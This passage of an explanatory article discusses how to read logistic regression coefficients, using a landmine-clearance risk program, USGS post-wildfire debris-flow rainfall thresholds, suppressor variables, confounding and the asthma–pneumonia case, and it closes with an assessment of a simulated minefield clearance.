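The training data make the double counting worse. Kischelewski and colleagues measure every mine in a field from every line, including mines that belong to other clusters. The risk from one line therefore already includes some unrelated mines, and the rule counts them again for each further line. If ten lines each give a tile the average risk of 4 percent, the total is 34 percent. Adding a line can never lower the total, so a map with many clusters tends to look dangerous everywhere. Using only the highest single risk would prevent this,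 but it would ignore real extra danger where two rows cross. A deminer who sees a high total far from any line should ask how many clusters went into it.

### A logistic regression that forecasters use

RestoreAI has no users yet, but weather forecasters in the western United States already use thresholds from a logistic regression. After a wildfire, heavy rain can set off a debris flow, a fast slurry of water, soil and rock. The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates how likely this is in each burned valley, and produced 438 such assessments between 2013 and 2022, according to *Post-Wildfire Debris Flows* (Rowan and Lipiec, 2023).

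The equation, known as M1, comes from Staley, Negri and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction of spatially explicit rainfall intensity–duration thresholds for post-fire debris-flow generation*. USGS's *Scientific background* gives it as

log-odds = −3.63 + 0.41*X*₁*R* + 0.67*X*₂*R* + 0.70*X*₃*R*

*R* is the rain, in millimetres, that falls in the wettest 15 minutes of a storm. *X*₁ is the share of the ground upslope that is at least 23 degrees steep and burned at moderate or high severity. *X*₂ is a satellite measure of how much the fire changed the ground, and *X*₃ describes how easily the soil erodes. Staley and colleagues divide the satellite measure by 1,000, which the USGS page doesn't mention. Entering a raw value of 400 instead of 0.4 would give a likelihood of practically 100 percent for a tenth of a millimetre of rain.

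In a valley where *X*₁ is 0.5, *X*₂ is 0.4 and *X*₃ is 0.25, each millimetre of rain adds 0.205 + 0.268 + 0.175 = 0.648 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.9. Six millimetres, roughly the storm that USGS uses for its maps, give a likelihood of 56 percent.

Rain multiplies every other feature in this equation, so steepness, burn and soil have no fixed odds ratios. If the steep, burned share of the valley rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the odds increase by a factor of 1.3 in a storm with 6 millimetres of rain and 1.6 in one with 12. Staley and colleagues chose this form because earlier equations added rain as a separate term. In one burned valley, the likelihood from an older equation fell to 50 percent only at a negative amount of rain, which made the equation useless for setting a threshold. M1 does better, although it still gives a likelihood of 2.6 percent with no rain.

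They also rejected some candidate equations by reading their coefficients. They kept only versions with positive coefficients and discarded any in which permeable soil raised the likelihood of a debris flow, because debris flows of this kind start when water runs off the surface. A geologist can make this check because every coefficient has a sign to compare with the physics.

### Solving the equation for rain

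A forecaster needs to know how much rain is dangerous, so Staley and colleagues solve the equation backwards. For a chosen likelihood *p*, the critical rainfall is

*R*ₚ = (ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + 3.63)/(0.41*X*₁ + 0.67*X*₂ + 0.70*X*₃)

At 50 percent the logarithm is zero, so the valley in the example has a threshold of 3.63/0.648 = 5.6 millimetres in 15 minutes, or 22.4 millimetres per hour. At 25 percent the threshold would be 15.6 millimetres per hour. Staley and colleagues suggest that a lower likelihood might suit a valley above a school, hospital or campground. Choosing the 50 percent level is a decision about how many false alarms people should accept for each missed flow, and it does not depend on the coefficients.

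Each fire covers many valleys, but forecasters commonly use one set of thresholds for the whole burned area. USGS calculates the 50 percent threshold for every small watershed and takes the median. When rainfall reaches the median, it has already passed the thresholds of about half the watersheds, some perhaps by a wide margin. A forecaster who sees only the median cannot know which watersheds these are. That information is available in USGS's *Postfire debris flow hazard assessment data*, which includes thresholds at several levels of likelihood.

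For the second year after a fire, USGS uses the rainfall for a 75 percent likelihood instead. In the example, this raises the threshold from 22.4 to 29.2 millimetres per hour. The change has the same effect as dividing the odds by three everywhere, whether or not the plants have grown back. *Characterizing changes in postfire debris-flow hazard as burned areas recover* (Graber, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting updated satellite measurements into M1 instead, so that the threshold follows each area's recovery.

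The National Weather Service uses the thresholds to issue watches and warnings before a storm arrives, according to USGS's *User Needs Assessment for Postfire Debris-Flow Inundation Hazard Products*. Its local offices work out the figures with USGS and other partners. For the Sacramento office, the National Weather Service (2026) listed a threshold of 0.30 inches (7.6 millimetres) in 15 minutes for an area that burned in 2026, and 0.50 inches for areas that burned in 2024. The list contains no coefficients or likelihoods. USGS also compares the thresholds with live rain gauges, but its public dashboard updates only every two hours, and debris flows can start within minutes of a cloudburst. Warnings must therefore rely largely on rain forecasts.

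A correct warning may not prevent deaths. Before the storm of January 2018 in Montecito, California, USGS had mapped a high likelihood of debris flows on the burned slopes. The Weather Service issued watches and warnings, and the county called for mandatory and voluntary evacuations. The debris flows still killed 23 people. Rowan and Lipiec point out that the assessments cover only the burned ground, while most of the damage happens further downhill, where the flows reach houses. M1 estimates whether a flow will start but has no term for where it will go.

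### How the equation has held up elsewhere

Staley and colleagues fitted M1 to 939 records from southern California and tested it on 611 from other parts of the West. They calculated a threat score by dividing the number of debris flows it correctly predicted by the sum of those flows, the flows it missed and the false alarms. The score was 0.42 in southern California and 0.39 elsewhere, which suggests that the equation generalizes well beyond the region where it was fitted.

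In southern California, M1 caught only 96 of 201 debris flows but raised just 30 false alarms. In the other areas, it caught 83 of 103 but raised 111 false alarms. The same threshold missed too many debris flows in southern California and raised too many false alarms elsewhere, but the score hid this difference because it counts both errors equally. Thresholds drawn from each region's own records scored 0.50 in California and 0.41 elsewhere. M1's main advantage is that it also works where nobody has kept such records.

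No rainfall threshold could cleanly separate the storms that caused debris flows from those that did not. In the same USGS records, *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction* (Ledingham, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a median peak intensity of 27 millimetres per hour in storms that caused debris flows and 14 in the others, but the highest intensity was 112 millimetres per hour in both groups.

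M1 also misses a larger share of debris flows in some regions than in others. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Benchmarking for Data-driven Post-Wildfire Debris Flow Prediction*, applied the unchanged equation to each region. It missed 1 of 18 debris flows in Montana, 9 of 25 in Orange and San Diego counties, which are part of the area it was meant to fit best, and 8 of 10 in southwestern Colorado. In southwestern Colorado, storms that caused debris flows had brought less rain on average than storms that did not. M1 can't represent this, because all its rain coefficients are positive. With only 15 records from the region, the reversal may be chance, or it may reflect a feature of the valleys that M1 leaves out. A forecaster could tell from the coefficients that M1 always treats more rain as more dangerous, but would need the local records to learn that this could fail.

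USGS researchers have since developed a successor. *Rainfall thresholds for postfire debris-flow initiation vary with short-duration rainfall climatology* (2025) links the rain needed for a debris flow to the local climate. Because rainfall that is routine in one region can be exceptional in another, *Improving estimates of postfire debris-flow hazard across the western United States* (Graber, Selander and colleagues, 2025) divides the measured intensity by that of a storm that occurs about once a year in the same place. A value of 2 means the rain was twice as intense as that storm.

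Graber, Selander and colleagues published the full version, *Regional models for postfire debris-flow likelihood and rainfall thresholds*, in September 2026. They used 3,788 observations from 67 burned areas, more than twice as many observations as Staley and colleagues had, and fitted one set of coefficients to all the data and separate sets to three ecological regions: Mediterranean California, the Upper Gila Mountains and the Western Cordillera. The new models perform about 15 to 60 percent better than M1 and raise fewer false alarms. When the paper came out, USGS was still using M1 for its assessments. The new models are still logistic regressions that a forecaster can read, but the forecaster now also needs to know which set of coefficients produced the threshold and what counts as a yearly storm in the valley being assessed.

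## What a coefficient does not show

A deminer who reads RestoreAI's weights can see exactly how the program turns two distances into log-odds. But the weights alone do not show that a feature with a large weight goes with mines, that one with a negative weight goes with safety, or what would happen if somebody changed either feature. Readers of a regression usually interpret weights in these ways.

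### A weight on a feature that has nothing to do with mines

Suppose a mine adds 10 units to a metal detector's reading. Iron-rich soil adds 20 units to that reading and to the reading of a second sensor, which responds only to the soil.

| Ground | Detector | Soil sensor | Detector minus soil sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soil, no mine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary soil, mine | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Iron-rich soil, no mine | 20 | 20 | 0 |
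| Iron-rich soil, mine | 30 | 20 | 10 |

If the four cases are equally common, the soil sensor alone is useless, because half the tiles at each of its readings hold a mine. The detector alone gives a higher reading for a clear tile in iron-rich soil than for a mine in ordinary soil. Subtracting the soil sensor's reading from the detector's separates mined tiles from clear ones perfectly, so the best rule gives the detector a weight of 1 and the soil sensor a weight of −1.

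Statisticians call a feature like the soil sensor a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the outcome and gets its weight because it cancels noise in another feature. A reader who took the −1 as evidence about mines would wrongly conclude that iron-rich soil is safer. An auditor might object that the score depends on the soil, although the weight makes the score independent of it.

The example follows one in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013). In their version, the two sensors record brain activity and the shared noise could be a heartbeat. They warned that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In another of their examples, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.04, compared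 with 0.83 for the informative channel and 0.92 for the weighted sum of both. Part of the imbalance comes from the units, since the uninformative channel varies much less. With both channels standardised, its weight would still be about 43 percent of the other's.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the size of the weight for two equally common classes with normally distributed noise:

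*w*₂/*w*₁ = −*c* *s*₁/*s*₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the informative feature and the suppressor, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of their noise, and *c* is the correlation between the two noises. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is −0.8 times the informative feature's weight. The true log-odds are a weighted sum in this setting, so a logistic regression fitted to enough data would give the same ratio.

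Explaining the regression with a second method doesn't necessarily help. Wilming and colleagues calculated the output of popular explanation methods for this classifier. SHAP and LIME, which divide a single prediction among the features, both gave the suppressor some importance. So did permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become. The result covers only a two-feature case in which the suppressor has no relation to the outcome, and real suppressors usually have some.

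*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model has to correct each reading for the patient's age, which gives age a weight. Such cases are probably common. The paper concludes that simple models share this limitation with explanations added afterwards, although a model with few features leaves less to investigate.

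Suppressors also complicate the sign check that Staley and colleagues used in choosing M1, their debris-flow equation. A feature that corrects an error in another feature can have an unexpected sign in an equation that predicts well, so an unexpected sign doesn't prove there is a mistake. Requiring the expected sign is still reasonable if geologists have to defend the equation.

### Checking features one at a time

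A table of correlations is enough to show the soil sensor's role. The soil sensor's correlation with mines is 0, the detector's is 0.45, and the correlation between the two sensors is 0.89. A feature with a large weight, no correlation with the outcome and a strong correlation with another feature is most likely a suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a more formal correction, the activation pattern. For a model with one output, it is the covariance of each feature with that output. In the table above, the pattern is 25 for the detector and 0 for the soil sensor. The weights can replace the pattern only if the features are uncorrelated with each other. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to models that are not weighted sums.

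Another approach is to remove the correlations before fitting the model, which is called whitening. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tested several versions on the two-feature problem from Wilming and colleagues. Only one, partial regression, removed the suppressor's influence.

Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that checks that look at one feature at a time miss features that matter only in combination. If soldiers mined the north side of a road in one sector and the south side in the next, neither the sector nor the side would correlate with mines, but together they would determine where the mines are. A logistic regression would also miss this pattern unless somebody added a term for the combination. The paper's own example, an outcome that is the product of two yes-or-no features, doesn't quite work, because each feature predicts the outcome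 by itself.

### Correlated features can trade weight

People misread a suppressor's weight even though the data determine it. When two features carry almost the same information, the data hardly determine their weights.

RestoreAI's two features can get into this position because of the shape of a field. Take a narrow field that crosses the fitted line at about 27 degrees. Every tile's distance from the line, δ, is then about half its progress along the line, γ. These three equations give the same risk for every tile in that field, but they disagree about a tile in a different field that lies on the line itself:

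| Log-odds | Tile in the narrow field, 200 m along and 100 m away | Tile on the line, 400 m along |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75 − 0.0055γ − 0.0110δ | 63% | 63% |
| 2.75 − 0.0110γ | 63% | 16% |
| 2.75 − 0.0220δ | 63% | 94% |

A deminer would conclude from the second equation that only progress matters, and from the third that only distance does. Data from the training field cannot show which conclusion is correct. In practice the features are never perfectly related, so the fitting procedure returns a single set of coefficients, but their values depend on the few tiles that break the pattern.

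Analysts look for this problem with the variance inflation factor. For two features with a correlation of *r*, it is

1/(1 − *r*²)

At a correlation of 0.95 the factor is about 10, which makes the margin of error on each coefficient about 3.2 times as wide as it would be without the correlation. This is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, which fitted weighted features to brain scans, mentions that correlated predictors make a model's weights less stable but leave its performance intact.

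A low factor doesn't guarantee that a coefficient has the sign people expect. Suppose that closeness to a road has a correlation of 0.10 with mines, closeness to an old front line has a correlation of 0.50 with mines, and the two features have a correlation of 0.30 with each other. In a linear regression on standardised features, the coefficient for the road is

(0.10 − 0.30 × 0.50)/(1 − 0.30²) = −0.055

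Tiles near a road hold more mines overall, but slightly fewer than other tiles equally close to the front. The variance inflation factor is only 1.10. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports a real case with the same factor, in which adding a correlated predictor to the regression changed the sign of the frequency coefficient for one of its language models.

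Adding a feature sometimes reveals a real effect. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* reanalyses an example by the statistician Edward Simpson in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died. The treatment looks useless until the analyst adds the patients' sex. Among men, 38 percent died with treatment and 43 percent without, and among women, 56 percent died with treatment and 60 percent without. A larger share of the treated patients were women, who died more often, and this hid the benefit. So the regression assigns a weight to a feature that is uncorrelated with the outcome whether the feature cancels noise or is a treatment that works.

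### Equally good equations that disagree

The three equations for the narrow field are an extreme case of a more general problem. When many features overlap, many models often have nearly the same accuracy but quite different coefficients. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A deminer may be told that a tile is dangerous "because of its distance from the line" when the coefficients of an equally accurate model would point to a different feature.

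Refitting the regression on resampled data shows how much the coefficients move. Caruana and colleagues, whose work on pneumonia comes up below, refitted their model 100 times and drew the spread around every curve. But stable coefficients can be falsely reassuring. Many programs penalize large weights, which makes them divide the weight evenly between two identical features on every refit, although any other division would have predicted equally well. For RestoreAI, a more useful test would be to fit the regression to fields of different shapes, where progress and distance vary separately.

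### Predicting and intervening

Even a stable coefficient on a feature that is correlated with mines does not show what would happen if somebody changed the feature. If soldiers fought along the roads and power lines follow the roads, tiles near a power line will hold more mines, but taking down the power line would remove none of them. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the feature and the outcome. Causation can also run the other way. Farmers abandon fields because they suspect mines, so "abandoned" would get a positive coefficient, but ploughing those fields to lower the risk would endanger the farmers.

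Martin and Haufe give an example in which the wrong reading is obviously absurd. Patients take a blood glucose test for diabetes after ignoring the instruction not to eat breakfast. In the simulated data, glucose *G* depends on the carbohydrates *C* in the breakfast and on whether the patient has diabetes:

*G* = 85 + 0.4*C* + 40 (if diabetic) + random noise

Fifteen percent of the patients have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule then gives the equation that a logistic regression with plenty of data would find:

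log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.40*G* − 0.16*C*

For a given glucose reading, the odds of diabetes are about one-fifth as high with each additional ten units of carbohydrate at breakfast. This is because breakfast is another possible explanation for a high reading, not because it protects against diabetes, so it is a suppressor like the soil sensor. Readers know this only because they know how breakfast, glucose and diabetes are connected. Martin and Haufe draw these connections as a causal diagram, with arrows from breakfast and diabetes to glucose, and use it to calculate each feature's importance, which is zero for breakfast. They argue that the data alone generally cannot supply such a diagram.

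Medical papers often list all the coefficients of a regression in their second table. Reading every coefficient in such a table as the effect of its own variable is known as the "Table 2 fallacy", which Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland described in a 2013 article. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a regression adjusts every coefficient for the same set of other variables, and a set that is right for one variable may be wrong for the next.

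In a minefield, the fallacy could lead officials to ignore the front line. Suppose soldiers dug trenches mostly near the front and laid mines mostly by the trenches. Sixty percent of the tiles near the front have a trench, against 10 percent of those further back. Mines lie in 20 percent of tiles with a trench and 2 percent of tiles without one, regardless of distance from the front. A regression with both features gives closeness to the front a coefficient of zero, because the trenches account for all of the difference. But 12.8 percent of the tiles near the front hold a mine, and only 3.8 percent of the others do. An official who read the zero as "the front doesn't matter" would badly underestimate the risk near the front in a district where nobody had mapped the trenches.

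Estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model, according to *Reflection on modern methods*. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, advises against reporting the coefficients of adjustment variables at all. That would be poor advice for a system like RestoreAI, because operators need every weight to follow the calculation. Two additions would reduce the danger of misreading the weights without hiding any of them. One is a note beside the weights explaining that they describe how the program scores a tile, and the other is a diagram of how the survey team believes fronts, trenches and mines are related.

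### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The best-known case of a misleading coefficient comes from American hospitals. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

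Neural networks were the most accurate models. The researchers compared models by their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, with 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

The project also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

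The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they still chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might have learned to predict a lower risk for them, and nobody would have noticed.

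Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Its advantage was that somebody could find the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number. The case is good evidence that readable models are easier to repair, but it provides no evidence that they learn fewer wrong things.

Deleting asthma and refitting the regression would probably shift part of its weight to related features, such as chronic lung disease. A positive weight has to come from medical judgement, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Caruana gave the North Carolina Medical Journal a similar example in 2024. If a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its records cannot show what would happen to such a patient without it.

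Someone also has to notice that a weight is wrong. Asthma stood out because doctors know that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible but still readable model to the same 14,199 patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected the same cause but could only recommend further investigation.

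Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that such a model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anybody used it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care that hospitals actually give, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without that care.

### Clear ground and unsearched ground

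Mine records have the same weakness, since a tile may have no recorded mine because nobody has looked. Suppose a district has 1,000 roadside tiles and 1,000 woodland tiles, and 50 tiles of each kind hold a mine. Teams have searched 80 percent of the roadside tiles and found mines in 40, and searched 10 percent of the woodland tiles and found mines in 5. If a program counts every tile without a find as clear, the recorded rates are 4 percent for roadside and 0.5 percent for woodland. A regression fitted to these records then estimates the odds of a mine in woodland at about one-eighth of the roadside odds, although both kinds of ground are equally dangerous.

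A deminer would find this error harder to catch than a doctor would find the asthma weight, because soldiers do mine roads and the error therefore sounds plausible. It would also reinforce itself, because teams following the map would return to the roadside and find more mines there, making the woodland look even safer by comparison.

Fitting the regression only to searched tiles gives 40 out of 800 and 5 out of 100, or 5 percent for both kinds of ground. But teams search first where they already suspect mines, instead of choosing tiles more or less at random within each kind of ground. The searched woodland may therefore be more dangerous than the rest, and its 5 percent rate may be too high for woodland as a whole. Anyone who refits RestoreAI to local records should at least keep "searched and clear" separate from "not yet searched", because the weights won't show whether the two were combined.

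### An odds ratio that changes without any bias

An odds ratio can change when an analyst adds a feature, even if there is no confounding and every record is correct. In this example, sandy and clay ground have equal numbers of tiles, and each has as many tiles near the line as far from it:

| Ground | Risk far from the line | Risk near the line | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 10% | 50% | 9 |
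| Clay | 50% | 90% | 9 |
| Both together | 30% | 70% | 5.4 |

Being near the line multiplies the odds by nine on both kinds of ground, from 1/9 to 1 on sand and from 1 to 9 on clay. The combined risks are plain averages of the risks on sand and clay, and their odds are 0.43 and 2.33, a ratio of 5.4. Statisticians call this difference non-collapsibility. It happens because the odds of an average risk differ from the average of the odds.

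A regression without soil type gives nearness a coefficient of 1.69, the logarithm of 5.4. Adding soil type raises it to 2.20. Both coefficients are right, because the first compares tiles across the whole field and the second compares tiles on the same kind of ground. The change is therefore not evidence that the older model was biased. The difference in risk stays the same, at 40 percentage points in every row.

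The effect is small when the outcome is rare. If the risks far from the line were 0.1 and 0.5 percent instead of 10 and 50 percent, the combined odds ratio would be 8.9. Few tiles in a real minefield hold a mine, so deminers can mostly ignore the effect. Debris-flow models often give likelihoods near 50 percent, so forecasters have more reason to be careful when they compare coefficients from models with different features.

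### Coefficients after clustering

The usual reading of a coefficient, with the other features held fixed, becomes difficult when an earlier step has produced the features.

*Modelling higher education dropouts using sparse and interpretable post-clustering logistic regression* (Nigri, Bilancia and colleagues, 2025) sorts Italian university students into clusters and lets each feature have a different effect in each cluster. Interaction terms add an amount θ to a feature's coefficient β for students in a particular cluster. The feature's odds ratio is e<sup>β</sup> in the reference cluster and e<sup>β + θ</sup> in that cluster, so no single odds ratio applies to all students.

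If a demining program worked this way, distance might have a coefficient of −0.0110 per metre in the reference cluster and an interaction term of +0.0055 in another. An extra hundred metres would multiply the odds by 0.33 in the reference cluster and by 0.58 in the other. A deminer who read only the row labelled "distance" would apply the reference cluster's figure to the whole field.

Nigri and colleagues also used the outcome, whether a student dropped out, as one of the clustering variables. This may help describe past students, but it makes prediction circular because the cluster labels already contain part of the answer. Nor can anyone assign current students to clusters in the same way, because their outcome is not yet known.

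Even specialists easily misread interactions. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* examined randomised trials published in ten leading medical journals in 2021. It found misinterpretations of the interaction coefficient in at least 39 of the 41 articles that used nonlinear regression to test whether a treatment worked better for some patients than others. An interaction coefficient of zero means that the odds ratio is the same in both groups, but the change in risk can still be very different.

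RestoreAI has no interactions and uses the same weights for every cluster, but its features depend on the clustering. In the earlier example of six finds along a track, the progress of one tile was 213 metres if the finds formed one cluster and 100 metres if they formed two. With a coefficient of −0.0055 per metre, splitting the finds into two clusters multiplies the tile's odds from the nearest line by almost two, with no new mine and no change in any coefficient. A new find can also move the line, which changes both features of every tile. The Bayesian version's samples show how uncertain the three weights are, but they are drawn with the lines fixed, so they probably understate how uncertain the risk is.

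### When the coefficients are enough

Most of these problems are arguably mistakes by readers, not defects of logistic regression, because an operator can use the coefficients to work out exactly what the program computed. If the soil sensor sticks at 20 on ordinary ground, a technician can tell from the weight of −1 that the score will be 20 too low. A doctor can see exactly how much asthma reduced a patient's score, which is what made the repair possible. Confounding and non-collapsibility do not affect these calculations. They matter when the operator has to decide whether the output is wrong, as every decision about an override requires.

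Even the narrower question gets an incomplete answer if the coefficients are only part of the model. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, built a credit-risk model that adds a neural network to a logistic regression. They remove from the network everything that a weighted sum of the features could express, because otherwise the division of work between the two parts, and with it the coefficients, would be arbitrary. They then measure how far the coefficients alone explain the model:

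- The explained share is the part of the variation in log-odds that comes from the coefficients.
- The disagreement rate is the share of applicants for whom the coefficients alone give a different yes-or-no answer from the full model, with the cut-off at a 50 percent risk of default.
- The sign error rate is the share of applicants for whom a small change that should raise the risk, according to a feature's coefficient, lowers it in the full model.

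They tested the model on eight public sets of loan records. These are the results for four of them, with the sign error rate of the worst feature:

| Records | Explained share | Disagreement rate | Highest sign error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Loan | 98% | 0.5% | 5% |
| UK Credit | 75% | 0.0% | 43% |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 53% | 8.4% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 40% | 3.4% | 22% |

In the Thomas Loan data, the coefficients would give an applicant nearly the whole explanation. In the Taiwanese records, they account for about half of the variation, and the direction they give for one feature is wrong nearly half the time.

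On UK Credit, the coefficients always led to the same decision as the full model, but for one feature they gave the wrong direction for 43 percent of applicants, so one measure is not enough. The perfect agreement is also weak evidence that the coefficients are good. Only 4 percent of these applicants defaulted, so both versions of the model probably put nearly everyone below the 50 percent cut-off, and they would agree even if the coefficients were poor. Mines are about as rare among the tiles in RestoreAI's training fields. A test of a demining model would therefore need to measure disagreement at the risk where teams change what they do, or compare the order in which the two versions would search the tiles.

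RestoreAI's regression consists only of its three weights, so its explained share would be 100 percent by definition. The method of Medina-Olivares and colleagues could still help during development. If a neural network added to the regression accounted for much of the variation, that would be a sign that the log-odds do not fall in a straight line with distance, which the demining experts' estimates already suggest.

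## The three steps joined and tested on minefield records

A mistake in the clustering, the line or the regression matters to a deminer only if it changes the finished map enough to change where the team goes. Kischelewski and colleagues tested the three steps together by replaying the clearance of a real minefield on a computer.

### Replaying the clearance of one field

The records come from one conflict in one country, which the researchers don't name for security reasons. They chose three regions with enough mines for training, 203 in all. These were anti-personnel mines of five types, usually laid by hand or from a moving vehicle. Two regions, with 106 and 60 mines, were the training data. The third, with 37 mines in 28 of its 1,260 tiles, was the test data.

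In the simulation, a virtual deminer clears one 25-by-25-metre tile at each step. The tile must be on the edge of the region or touch a cleared tile. The deminer works row by row until the program has a pattern, then always takes the reachable tile with the highest risk. The program recalculates the risks after every 25 tiles. A team of ten clears about one tile a day, so a real team on that schedule could work for five weeks from a map that didn't include its latest finds. Each version ran four times, once from each side of the region.

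The researchers measured performance with a Demining Score. At each step *i* they recorded the share of all mines found so far, *l*ᵢ, and they averaged it over all *n* tiles:

*d* = (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + … + *l*ₙ)/*n*

In a field with four tiles and one mine, finding the mine at the first step gives shares of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a score of 1. Finding it at the third step gives 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a score of 0.5. One minus the score is the average share of the field that the team has cleared before it reaches each mine.

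| Search | Demining Score | Tiles cleared before half the mines are found | Before 90% are found | Before the last is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.430 | 55.8% | 88.3% | 99.4% |
| Row by row | 0.500 | 46.0% | 86.1% | 94.8% |
| Straight lines | 0.644 | 39.1% | 59.5% | 71.6% |
| Curves | 0.593 | 41.6% | 70.1% | 84.6% |
| Curves with expert estimates (Bayesian) | 0.603 | 38.1% | 71.4% | 94.4% |

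With straight lines, the virtual deminer reached the average mine after searching 36 percent of the field instead of 50 percent. That is about 180 tiles sooner, or 180 working days for a team of ten. All three versions of RestoreAI performed much like the row-by-row search for the first 300 tiles, and their lead was largest after about 600.

### How strong the evidence is

The row-by-row search would have scored 0.500 in practically any minefield. Its score is an average over routes in opposite directions, and if one route reaches a mine at step *t*, the opposite route reaches it at about step *n* − *t* + 1, where *n* is the number of tiles. As a fraction of *n*, the two steps average (*n* + 1)/(2*n*) for any *t*. For 1,260 tiles that is 0.5004, exactly the score in the paper. The baseline therefore represents a team that picks its starting side at random, whereas a team with some idea of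 where the mines were would start on the better side.

A completely random order would also average 0.5004. The random search probably scored lower because it had to work inwards from the edges while most of the mines lay further in.

Kischelewski and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would probably beat both baselines, for instance by skipping tiles under a lake. A more important omission is a baseline that clears the tiles nearest to the latest find. Mines tend to lie near other mines, so this simple rule might achieve much of RestoreAI's gain without lines or regression. That comparison is needed to tell how much the lines contribute.

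Clearance in the test region may also have been unusually easy to improve. Clearing its 79 hectares would take about 13,000 deminer-days, or 355 per mine, which is about five times the usual median. The grid probably includes a lot of ground that a survey would have excluded before clearance, and a program that postpones empty ground helps most when there is a lot of it.

The paper repeatedly calls the improvements "significant" but reports no statistical test. The four runs can't replace a test because they all search for the same 37 mines. If RestoreAI were no better than a row-by-row search, it would still win in about half of all fields by chance. It would take five wins in five fields for the probability of winning every time by chance to fall to 3 percent.

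The simulation also makes several assumptions that favor the program. Every tile takes the same time to clear, whatever the terrain. The virtual deminer misses nothing in a tile it has cleared, and crossing the field to the next tile takes no time. No real team has used the system. The researchers propose comparing teams that use RestoreAI with teams that do not, which would address all of these points.

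### Why straight lines did better

Tight bends in some of the fitted curves may explain the result, as Kischelewski and colleagues suspect, but the two versions differed in more than the shape of the line. The straight version grouped finds up to 100 metres apart and counted each mine 30 times in training, while the ordinary curved version grouped finds up to 50 metres apart and counted each mine 90 times. The researchers tuned these settings on only two fields, choosing from nine combinations for straight lines and 27 for curves, which also need a smoothness setting. With so little data, the larger number of combinations for curves raised the chance of picking one that suited only the training fields. Running both versions with the same radius and weight would be a fairer test.

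The researchers also observed that extending their straight lines sometimes led to other clusters, so a line that describes its own row badly can still help locate clusters elsewhere in the field.

Luck could also explain the whole difference. The straight version leads the curved one by 0.051. It would have the same lead if it found just one batch of ten mines 240 tiles sooner and the rest no sooner or later. The figure for the last mine is even more fragile because it depends on one mine. It probably also comes from the slowest of the four runs, because every percentage in the results corresponds to a whole number of tiles, and averages of four runs seldom would.

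The researchers recommend straight lines but want more test data before drawing a firm conclusion. That seems right, since nothing in the results justifies the extra effort of checking a curve.

### One wrong grouping, followed to the end

Suppose one row of four finds runs east from a marker post, at 0, 40, 80 and 120 metres. A second row of three runs north along a line that starts 200 metres east of the post, with finds at 40, 80 and 120 metres along it. The closest finds in the two rows are 89 metres apart. A radius of 75 metres keeps the rows separate, but the straight version's radius of 100 metres joins them.

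PCA then draws one line through all seven finds. It runs 27 degrees north of east and follows neither row, although it accounts for 92 percent of the variance. The regression measures every tile from this line. The demining experts' equation, log-odds = 2.75 − 0.0055γ − 0.0110δ, gives these risks for two tiles:

| Tile | Rows kept separate | Rows joined |
|---|---|---|
| On the first row's path, 400 metres west of the post | 56% | 10% |
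| On neither row's path, 560 metres east and 260 metres north of the post | 15% | 51% |

The equation overstates the risks, but their order has reversed, so the team would now search the wrong tile first.

Checking each step against its own input would reveal no fault. The clustering joined finds that were less than 100 metres apart, PCA found the best straight line through them, and the regression applied its weights correctly. The mistake is invisible on a map that shows only the risks but easy to see on a map of the finds, where the cluster is L-shaped and the line misses one find by 40 metres.

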